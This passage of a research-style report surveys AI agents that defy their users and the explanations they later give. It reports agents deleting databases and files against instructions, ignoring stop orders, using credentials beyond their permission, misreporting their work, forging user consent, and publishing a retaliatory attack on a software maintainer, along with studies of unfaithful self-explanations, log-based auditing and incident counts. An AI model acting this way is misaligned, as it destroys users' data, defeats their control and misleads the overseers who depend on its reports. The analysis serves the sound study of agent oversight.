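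*When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises the closest parallel to an AI agent ignoring its user, an experiment in which a robot departed from a person's instruction and then gave one of several explanations, or none. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted an integrity failure. The most effective explanation may not be the true one, so developers who train an agent on users' approval of its explanations could be rewarding it for falsely blaming outside circumstances.

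Promises are also risky because a system may break them. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews research on how robots recover from failures, trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. Echo's apology ended with "It won't happen again", a promise that may be hard for a system to guarantee.

Apologies, denials and promises all become less effective with repetition. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, had 400 people work in a virtual warehouse, most of them with a robot that fetched the wrong box three times in ten. After each mistake, depending on the group, the robot apologised, denied the error, promised to do better or stayed silent. Apologies and denials varied in effectiveness with how much of a mind people saw in the robot. Esterwood and Robert had expected an apology to persuade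 only people who thought the robot could feel regret. If that is right, the impression of agency that makes a violation feel like betrayal may also make the apology more believable.

The University of Michigan describes another of their studies, in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after three violations. Actions seem to work better. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research in which a robot that demonstrably improved ended up more trusted than it was at the start.

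This looks inconsistent with the calendar agent, which did not regain its users' trust even after it went back to asking permission. The reason may be that skill is easier to demonstrate than honesty. A robot shows that it can pick the right boxes by picking them, but an agent that asks permission on Friday has not shown that it will ask on Monday. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues made this objection. Settling the doubt would take a long record or a technical restriction that made the forbidden action impossible.

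Users may not clearly separate failures of competence from failures of integrity. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* notes that a failure of competence in one area can make users doubt a system's integrity in another.

### Users who could not follow the agent

Users must know that something went wrong before trust can be repaired. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) found in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* that users often did not know. They watched 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial products, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each participant did two of three tasks while thinking aloud: planning a holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

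Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many users did not notice that anything had failed. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing". Those who noticed the lack of progress blamed the website, the security settings on their own computers, or themselves. None of the explanations that Shome and colleagues report involves a motive. Weak feedback, which Woods and Sarter identified as a cause of automation surprise, evidently confused these users without making them suspicious, though they also had very little to lose.

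Ordinary design choices also confused users. When making slides, Operator repeatedly asked people to press "Take Over", sign in to Google Slides, and hand control back. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves. One complained that it was like giving somebody a job and having them throw it back. Manus wrote the slides in HTML, the code behind web pages, which surprised another user and made the process hard for a non-programmer to oversee.

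Participants still liked the agents. Average usability scores ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100 across agents and jobs, though the researchers suspect that novelty helped. People can evidently be satisfied with an agent whose actions they do not understand, at least for an hour and on easy jobs.

### The controls people asked for

Participants in these studies mostly wanted to see more of what the AI was doing and to make more of the decisions themselves. The drawbacks below come partly from their comments and partly from the researchers' reasoning, because nobody has measured and compared them.

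| Control | Who asked for it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A preview before the agent acts | 15 of the 20 students who used OpenClaw | Slows the agent down, and may be impractical when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones |
| Stronger confirmation prompts | 13 of the 20 students | Interrupts the user, who may stop reading the prompts |
| A pause or stop button | Several users of Operator and Manus | Works only if someone is watching and can tell that something is wrong |
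| Updates on progress | Some users of Operator and Manus, while others wanted only the result | Buries the important steps in long logs |

Pochampally and colleagues suggest reducing the interruptions by setting permissions for each type of action, so that an agent might always ask before sending email but never before searching a folder. They acknowledge that too many settings could lead people to accept the defaults. An agent that is too cautious can also lose trust. One of the people who read the logs for Oh and colleagues stopped trusting an agent because it asked twice more after the user had told it not to.

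Another problem with a stop button is that people like agents to work while they are away. In the same study, 64.4 percent of responses favoured having the agent work overnight rather than immediately, even when immediate help would have needed only ten minutes of review. One participant who preferred the daytime pointed out that a sleeping user can't correct the agent when it makes a mistake.

Previews and prompts deal well with delegation regret because the user makes the final decision, but they are much weaker against errors. In the junction case, a preview might have shown that the agent was about to clear out an old test environment. The developer would probably have approved this, since it was part of the job. To catch the fault, the developer would have had to read the script and notice how it handled nested folders, and Virk and Liu's participants missed serious flaws even when they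 were looking for them.

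## Users' accounts of AI agents that defied them, and the explanations the agents gave

The students who tested OpenClaw risked none of their own data. Other people have lost real data to agents they had told to hold back, and some published what they saw within a day or so. Three of the five people described below also demanded an explanation from the agent, which participants in the experiments rarely did.

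### A database deleted during a freeze

Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies and runs the business community SaaStr, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit's AI agent, which wrote code from his descriptions. He was suspicious before anything serious went wrong. According to Tom's Hardware, by the eighth day he was complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data" and had nicknamed the agent "Replie", although he still liked its ideas and its writing. He also declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything, and by SaaStr's count he gave it eleven warnings in capital letters.

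On the ninth day Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies. He asked it, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent replied that it had "panicked" and called its conduct a "catastrophic failure of judgment", according to SFist (2025). It also wrongly told him that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work".

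Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr's later account says that the agent "lied" (the quotation marks are SaaStr's) and tried to conceal the deletion. But it also says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so the agent may simply have been wrong. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the eleven warnings were just text for the model to weigh against the rest of the conversation. Lemkin had also not realised that the app used a single database for both testing and live data.

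### Stop orders from a phone

Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had tried the AI agent OpenClaw for weeks on an unimportant inbox and come to trust it. In February 2026 she pointed it at her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. She was on her phone when the agent's commands began to appear, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for old email.

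Screenshots that Willison (2026) describes show Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop and do nothing at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept deleting. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and, as Tom's Hardware reports, killed the processes there.

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," as Landymore quotes in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. Taken literally, this is an admission of knowing disobedience. Yue, however, attributed the failure to *compaction*, in which the agent software summarizes the older part of a conversation that has grown too long for the model. She concluded that the summary had left out her instruction.

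If she is right, the model did not have the instruction in its context when it began deleting. It could "remember" the instruction later because her question had brought it back, or because the model had found a saved copy. OpenClaw does make such copies. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues explain in *Agents of Chaos* that it prompts the agent to save important information to files before a compaction.

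However, compaction explains only how the incident began. The loss of an older message does not explain why new orders to stop had no effect while the agent was working. The software may not have passed new messages to the model until the run ended, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshots are consistent with both explanations, and only a log of when each message reached the model could distinguish between them.

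### An attack on a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he closed a code change proposed by MJ Rathbun, an AI agent he had never used, because the project requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. The agent then published a blog post about him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and mixed research into his past contributions with invented details.

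He concluded that the agent was trying to force its code into the software by damaging his reputation, and that probably no human had told it to. "The appropriate emotional response is terror," he wrote. The agent ran on a stranger's computer, so he could not inspect it or switch it off. Instead, he published his account and asked the owner to get in touch. His readers disagreed about what was behind the agent's behavior. One saw "a conscious mind having feelings", while another thought a human was role-playing through a language model.

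The agent's owner came forward anonymously and released its instructions, which Shambaugh reproduces in a follow-up post. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, then mostly left it alone, answering its messages with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". A file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole.

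Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20 percent that the owner directed or approved it, and 5 percent that there was no autonomous agent and a human was behind the post. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, and it researched and wrote long posts faster than a human could. However, the owner could not be verified, waited six days to speak and could have made up the personality file. Nobody but the owner has logs of what the agent did outside GitHub, the site that hosts the project. It is also unclear who wrote the combative lines in the file, because it included an invitation for the agent to edit it.

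If the file is genuine, the attack hardly reflects a hidden aim. The agent pursued its purpose publicly under a consistent name, and its instructions make a hostile reaction to rejection fairly unsurprising. The owner had supplied the purpose and the personality, or at least their first draft, but Shambaugh could see neither when the post appeared.

### A confession in writing

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use to run their bookings. On a Friday in April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a login credential that did not match. In Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The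 deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and its recent backups.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied with a list of its failings, including "I violated every principle I was given" and "I guessed instead of verifying". It also quoted a rule against destructive commands that it said it had broken. Crane made the reply the main evidence in his post, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

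Crane then restored a three-month-old backup, spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails, and contacted lawyers. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the missing data was eventually recovered. By the time he posted, Crane had learned that the credential he had created for managing web domains could be used to delete anything in the account. Railway had not warned him of this when he created it.

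### A lost syllabus

In autumn 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message in which the agent said it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes "by accident" and that "they are not restored". It asked whether he could recover them from Dropbox. Baude had suspected nothing before he read the message. He replied "WTF". The agent answered that he was right to be angry and that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness", according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*.

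According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, the user recovered everything from Dropbox and told the story as a public service announcement. The agent's first message had told him which files were missing, that they were still missing, and where a copy might be, which was all he needed. Its second message attributed the deletion to a character flaw, carelessness. That explanation does not identify the command that went wrong or help anybody prevent the next deletion.

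### What they did next

Only Yue had a chance to stop the agent, because she happened to be watching, and even she had to do it by hand. Crane's database was gone in nine seconds, and Baude was out of the room.

Several users and vendors restricted what agents could reach, or urged others to. Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files, to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted about 15 years of family photographs. He later advised keeping it away from anything "hard to repair", as Landymore reports in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*. Replit gave its customers separate databases for testing and live use, limited the agent to the test database by default, and announced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Crane argued that rules written into a model's instructions are only advisory, and that the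 systems an agent acts on must enforce them.

The cases support him. A written rule works only if the model receives it, still has it when it acts and gives it enough weight. Removing a permission works whether the agent made a mistake, tends to press on or is pursuing an aim of its own, so the user doesn't have to find out which first. Backups have the same advantage. Lemkin, Baude and Davidov all recovered their data from copies or earlier versions, but Crane's experience shows that the agent must not be able to delete the backups along with the original.

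People disagreed most about blame. Crane wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative", but he devoted most of his post to the failings of Cursor and Railway and said little about what the agent might have wanted. Tom's Hardware notes that he held Railway's design more responsible than the agent. Yue blamed herself ("Rookie mistake tbh"), as did Alexey Grigorev, who runs a community for people who work with data. The Blaze's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* describes how Claude Code deleted files during a server move, and Grigorev later said he had been "overly reliant" on it. Lemkin faulted both Replit and his own assumptions.

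Other users mostly blamed the victims. Programmers asked Yue how a safety specialist could have let this happen. The Stack wondered whether Lemkin was gullible to believe the agent about the rollback when Replit's quick-start guide described the feature. A commenter on Baude's post asked why clever people give agents access to anything valuable. The implied advice is often sound, but it does not explain why the agent acted as it did. Blaming the victims probably also discourages people with less standing than a law professor from reporting similar incidents.

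### What published accounts leave out

These accounts cannot show how often agents defy their users, because people rarely write about jobs that went well. They also write about a failure only if they notice it, find it remarkable and don't mind looking foolish. When Shapira and colleagues had twenty AI researchers probe a group of agents for two weeks, some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An ordinary user might have believed such a report and never known there was a failure to write about.

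Causes are just as hard to determine from a single case. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that read ordinary technical material, then installed software without authorisation and sought wider privileges, despite earlier guidance against this. The paper states that one incident cannot establish how common such behaviour is, what mechanism produced it or whether another model would have done the same. Nor does the paper establish that the reading caused the behaviour, because the agent had already shown an interest in the tool.

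Some of the facts in users' accounts come from the agent, which is a further weakness. The Verge warns of this in the PocketOS case. Crane writes that the agent deleted the volume to "fix" the mismatched credential, and the same reason appears in nearly the same words in the agent's confession, so readers cannot tell whether he had another source for it. Lemkin never published his full prompts. How much readers can learn from these accounts therefore depends partly on how far they can believe an agent's explanation of itself.

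### How a model can explain an act without knowing its cause

An agent's *self-explanation* is what it says when asked why it did something. The agent produces it the same way it produces its other text, and the PocketOS case shows the steps.

1. The model receives one long text containing its rules, the task and the results of earlier commands. It performs a vast number of calculations on this text and outputs a command to delete a volume. The agent's log records the command but not the calculations.
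2. The agent software runs the command and adds both the command and the result to the text.
3. The user asks why. The software adds the question, and the model begins a new round of calculations on the longer text.
4. The model writes an answer a fragment at a time, choosing continuations that its training made likely. It has learned from a great many human apologies and accident reports, and the people or programs that graded its answers probably favoured frank and contrite ones.

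The connection between the first step and the third is weak. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that the second computation draws on whatever drove the first. It could build a plausible story from the visible text, as an outsider could. Better information may be available while a conversation continues, because a language model can reuse some intermediate results from earlier text. A compaction or a new session usually discards these results and leaves only text.

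The PocketOS agent had its rules and the deletion command in the same text, so its confession could list the rules that the command broke without any information about why the agent had issued it. Crane found the list damning because the agent had written it itself. But an agent's ability to recite a rule afterwards does not show that it considered the rule before acting or knowingly disregarded it.

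The wording of a question also affects the agent's explanation. Lemkin's question already contained the full accusation: the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* describes an incident that the agent first reported, unprompted, as a technical failure caused by missing software. In a later structured debrief, the agent described it as a policy violation. The paper recommends structured questioning because an unprompted report may repeat the agent's framing from during the incident. That is reasonable, but the second account is not necessarily closer to the cause, since a debrief about policy encourages the agent to explain the event in those terms.

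A confession usually mixes claims that a user can check with claims that nobody can.

| What the agent claimed | What could check it |
|---|---|
| The user never asked for a deletion (PocketOS) | The conversation, which contains every request |
| It had not read Railway's documentation (PocketOS) | The log of files and pages it opened |
| A rollback was impossible (Replit) | The documentation, or an attempt |
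| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment (PocketOS) | Any reasoning it wrote before the command, and then only partly |
| It had "panicked" (Replit) | Nothing available to a user |

### Experiments on stated reasons

To test whether an explanation is accurate, researchers need to know the real cause in advance. A common method is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark pointing to one of the answers. If the model picks that answer only when the hint is present, the hint changed its choice, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models generally gave a rationalisation instead, and that models which wrote out their reasoning acknowledged the hints they had used in only a minority of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026), which extends such tests to models that anyone can download,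 notes that earlier studies had each covered at most four models.

The survey compares these results with classic experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. An employee's explanation for deleting a database has some of the same problems as an AI agent's.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether a model that describes its faults well is less prone to them. Researchers asked six leading models to judge which of several answers a teenager had written, then told them the truth and asked for an explanation. The models almost always accepted responsibility, blaming the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 sessions, and in the passages the researchers read, it was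 describing its own reasoning. The stereotype also influenced DeepSeek V4 more than any other model.

On this evidence, Baude's agent could have explained its carelessness perfectly and been just as likely to delete the files again. But the experiment involved guessing an author's age, and the researchers counted words without judging each explanation in full, so it does not measure how often coding agents repeat mistakes they have admitted.

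*What Would Falsify It?* cautions against reading too much into the hint experiments. When a model's explanation leaves out a known cause, the model may have had no access to that cause, or it may have used it in composing the answer without naming it. The two cases look identical from outside, and telling them apart requires examining the model's internal workings. The practical result for a user is similar, because neither explanation reveals the cause.

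### Evidence that some self-reports carry information

Models may still know something about themselves. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on the first model's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had information an observer lacked. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained models on fixed explanations while the models' behaviour drifted, and the models' own explanations matched their new behaviour more closely than they matched the training explanations.

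By contrast, Song and colleagues found that a model's judgments about grammar tracked the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than they tracked another model's. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that similarity between models largely explained any apparent advantage a model had in describing itself, because it was describing how models of its kind behave.

In a more direct test, researchers find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, add it while the model is working, and ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the pattern and named the concept. It did so immediately, before its own output could have given the concept away. The paper warns that even when the detection is real, the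 rest of the model's answer may be invented.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scores such answers by hits and false alarms. The model's success depended heavily on the concept. It detected 242 of the 500 concepts tested at least 32 percent of the time and the other 258 less often.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a user's situation, because they inserted a concept into the model earlier in the conversation and asked about it later. The model, the openly available Qwen-32B, detected only 0.3 percent of insertions by default. After it had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It also got better at identifying which of nine concepts they had inserted, with the information in its answers rising from 0.61 to 1.05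 bits. That is about a third of the 3.2 bits needed to identify nine equally likely concepts perfectly.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found signs inside the model that it had detected an inserted concept when its output said there was none. A model can therefore retain information about the past that is missing from its answers to the user. Explaining why an agent deleted a database is much harder than naming an inserted concept, since the deletion may have had many causes at once. A user judging a single confession also doesn't know how often agents give false ones.

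### When a log is better evidence

A log recorded automatically by the surrounding software is a better source on what an agent did than the agent's own report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such logs with agents' closing reports in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only broad types of action, such as reading or editing. Reports covered no more of the actions in sessions that later needed human correction.

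A short report isn't necessarily a bad one, since most developers do not want to hear about every file the agent opened. The second finding is more worrying. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how well the sequence of steps in a report matched the agent's original plan, and subtracted how well it matched the log:

drift = (share of reported steps that fit the plan) − (share of reported steps that fit the log)

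Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file and edits it twice. If it reports reading, editing and testing, all three steps match the plan but only two match the log, so the drift is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Across the 2,327 sessions that contained a plan, a log and a report, reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Users are therefore most likely to read a tidied account when the agent has done something they did not expect.

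Having another AI check agents' claims against the log may not help. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model do this, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. They found 63 claims unsupported, of which the model had accepted 37. They did not choose the claims to be typical, so the figures do not show how often agents make unsupported claims, but they do show that the model was much too lenient.

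A log can show whether an instruction was still in the text the model received, which command ran, and whether the agent tried again after a refusal. The agent's own explanation is useful mainly as a guide to where to look. Davidov's agent named the command it had run and the folder it had emptied, and he could have confirmed both in a minute. Statements an agent makes before it acts are also better evidence than those it makes afterwards, because they cannot be a response to the user's anger. Grigorev's agent announced "I will do a terraform destroy", a command that tears down servers and databases, and he would have learned more from that line at the time than from any apology.

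Logs may also omit messages that the software held back, and an agent with wide enough permissions can alter log files on the machine where it runs, so a copy kept elsewhere is safer. Even a complete log of the PocketOS incident would show only the search for a credential and the deletion command, not whether the model had mistaken the volume for a test copy.

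## How common the experience is, from incident counts and surveys

Single accounts such as Lemkin's and Yue's give no rates, but researchers can collect many accounts and judge them by one standard. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) did this with posts on X. It counted 698 separate incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 in which an AI system appeared to work against its user's intentions, hide something, or both. The three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project.

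### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The count took four stages.

1. A program collected posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word connected with scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and came with an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap, fast language model threw out posts that were clearly irrelevant, such as marketing and general hype. The researchers told it that missing a real case was far worse than letting in a borderline one, and that it should rate a post higher when in doubt. It let through 183,420 posts, or 5.4 percent.
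3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post together with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5.
4. Software grouped posts that described the same event in similar words. It then merged groups that concerned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts were similar enough. The researchers checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. This left 698 incidents.

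The researchers wanted images and links because a transcript is better evidence than a description of one. They consider shared chatbot links impossible to fake, but anyone can doctor a screenshot, and the researchers looked into the background of only some cases.

### What a score of five means

Each score reflects both how strong the evidence is and how serious the behaviour is. The table summarises the scoring rules and gives the number of incidents at each qualifying score.

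| Score | What the post contains | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Nothing relevant, or a plain error, joke or misuse by the user | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an error or a misreading is at least as likely | Not counted |
| 4 | Evidence of something unusual, with an innocent explanation still plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, with innocent explanations less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
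| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of a multi-step departure from what the user wanted, or of notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Almost three-quarters of the incidents got the lowest qualifying score. The researchers call the incidents "scheming-related", a much looser term than scheming. Misalignment alone is enough, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think some of the incidents probably were small-scale scheming, mostly by agents that pretended to have done work, but they accept that it is hard to be sure about any single one. They also accept that the most harmful incidents, such as deleted databases,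 may be better explained by an agent misreading its instructions or failing to foresee the consequences.

The agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh was the only incident to score 8, the highest score in the collection. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the owner's instructions did not explicitly call for anything like it. But those instructions were combative in places and nobody has verified them, so the case is still open to argument.

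Another entry is evidently about Summer Yue's inbox. The paper's summary describes the agent as "explicitly ignoring" her orders to stop and omits her own explanation, compaction. This is a general problem with scoring posts, because the scoring model receives only what the user chose to show, which often includes the agent's confession, and has no access to the logs.

### How reliable the scoring is

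To test the scoring, two experts applied the same rules to 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they agree perfectly, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The experts agreed at 0.70, conventionally called substantial. The researchers then compared nine language models' scores with a consensus of the experts' scores, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, at 0.77.

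These results do not show that the model judges better than the experts do. An average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's, so it is easier to agree with. The researchers also chose Opus 4.6 because it did best on these same 52 posts, so some of its lead may have been luck.

A bigger problem is that the 52 posts deliberately included examples of each behaviour, while nearly all of the 183,420 posts that the model had to score were irrelevant. If the model wrongly gave a 5 or more to just one in 500 of the posts that did not deserve it, that would produce about 366 false alarms, or two-fifths of the 895. The real figure could be far lower, since the researchers told the model, when in doubt, to choose the lower score and assume an ordinary error. But they concentrated their own reading on high-scoring incidents and on behaviours of special interest. A random sample of the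 516 incidents at the bottom of the scale would have given a better idea of how many are genuine.

### Why 0.5 percent is not the share of suspicions that are right

Of the 183,420 screened posts, 895, or 0.5 percent, reached a score of 5. This percentage does not measure how often users' suspicions are justified, so it does not show that nearly everyone who suspects an AI tool is wrong.

These counts can't be used to work out how often users' suspicions are correct. The researchers built the first screen to let doubtful posts through, so the 183,420 include jokes, second-hand commentary and complaints about plain mistakes, many by people who suspected nothing. Several posts can also describe the same event. The 895 are posts with good evidence attached. If a user correctly suspected an agent, their post would still score only a 2 without a transcript, and a 3 or a 4 if the screenshot left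 room for an innocent explanation. Some of the 895 may also describe errors that looked sinister. To measure how often suspicion is right, someone would have to start with a sample of people who had a suspicion and investigate each case.

### Why the count rose almost fivefold

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month of the study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase that is far too large to be chance. The number of posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450, and the number that mentioned AI along with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. A general increase in complaints about AI therefore cannot explain most of the rise in incidents.

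That leaves several explanations, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not choose between them. AI systems may have become more inclined to act against their users. They may have become more capable, and so able to get further when they went wrong. People may have used agents more, or for bigger jobs. Or users may have become more likely to post good evidence of incidents.

Wider use could explain much of the rise in incidents. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and several new models suited to agents followed over the next four months. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in February as in October, incidents would have risen fivefold with no change in the rate of misbehavior per task.

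Publicity could also have affected the count. The stories of Yue's inbox and the attack on Shambaugh both spread in February, the last month of the count, and anyone who had read them knew that a screenshot of a disobedient agent would get attention. The comparison with screened posts does not rule this out, because the number of people complaining could have stayed the same while more of them attached the log.

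### The count since March

CLTR now keeps a running count of incidents, the Loss of Control Observatory. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. In the 30 days to 7 August it recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. By 9 August it had identified 1,664 incidents. These are apparently all from 2026, since The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) gives "more than 1,600" as the total for the year.

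The near-doubling in July followed an unusually low June. June averaged 5.3 incidents a day, about half the rate in the last month of the original study, and July's average of 9.9 a day was a return to about that earlier rate. The drop in June is hard to reconcile with the idea that incidents simply track the spread of agents, unless people used agents much less that month, which seems unlikely. Some of the recovery may have come from users watching their own agents more closely after OpenAI revealed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, but nobody has tested this.

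The observatory also reports that a growing proportion of incidents show more severe signs of deception, although most have caused no significant harm. IT之家 lists some recent incidents in which agents inserted false user messages into a conversation to simulate consent, and one imitated its user's writing style in an invented order to delete a folder of source code. This is worrying for anyone who relies on the conversation to check what they asked for.

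Forged consent may still have an ordinary cause. A language model that fails to stop at the end of its turn can go on to write the user's next message. If the software does not mark who wrote each message, the agent may then follow an instruction the user never gave. To the user, this would look very much like deliberate forgery, and a screenshot of it would probably receive a high score.

### Who gets counted

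An incident enters the observatory's figures only if somebody notices it, thinks it important and reports it publicly on X. Eastern Eye says that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. Developers use agents heavily, can read a log and are used to discussing faults in public. A receptionist whose AI tool quietly skips half a mailing list is less likely to notice, and a programmer at a bank may notice but not be allowed to post the transcript.

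For these reasons, Shaffer Shane and colleagues believe the true number is almost certainly higher than their count. They are probably right, because the incidents nobody posts would far outnumber the errors among the 698, even if the error rate were fairly high. They compare their method with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators do not assume every report is correct, but they investigate sudden clusters. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows the method's limit, because regulators cannot work out how risky a medicine is from these reports unless they know how many people took it.

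The method is also more likely to capture behaviour that is easy to see. The researchers found no clear cases of an AI system giving a false account of its own reasoning, and suggest such cases may be too subtle for users to notice. The experiments on hidden interference support this suggestion, since participants caught errors more easily than omissions.

### Incidents found by people with access to logs

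Researchers with logs and time to read them can find cases that users miss. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, keeps a collection called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. As of June 2026, it contained 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The collection began with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed agents used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment.

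METR grades each case for overreach and for deception. Overreach counts only if the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, so a script that deletes live files through a junction the agent did not foresee would not qualify. Deception covers steps to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to users or discouraging them from looking into a falsehood (METR, 2026).

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

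These figures do not translate into rates, because of how METR chose the cases:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of models. It had found more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated, and after a quick review it kept the ones that seemed most interesting.
- 24 came from public documents, and METR believes that most of these occurred in real use. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that a company publishes with a new model, and three were in an OpenAI blog post.
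- Two came anonymously from companies in the assessment.

METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, which makes the collection more relevant to ordinary use. But a model that cheated in a dull and obvious way was less likely to be included than one that hid its cheating, so readers cannot conclude from the 25 out of 44 that 57 percent of overreaching agents also deceive. The large number of cases from Anthropic also does not show that its models behave worse than others, since a company that publishes more detail gives METR more to include. Another weakness is that a Claude Opus 4.7 model ranked the incidents within each level of severity, and seven of them came from that model's own system card. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

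The five hardest cases matter most for users, because a person who is still fooled after checking doesn't know there is a problem to post about on X. Closer review would presumably have exposed the problem in the other 39 cases, but few people in the experiment by Li and colleagues looked that closely.

### Totals that differ by orders of magnitude

Incident counts depend heavily on their sources. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of every kind between May and July 2026. The CLTR observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone, although it covers only one kind. The database relies heavily on news stories, which rarely cover incidents such as an agent pushing code without permission.

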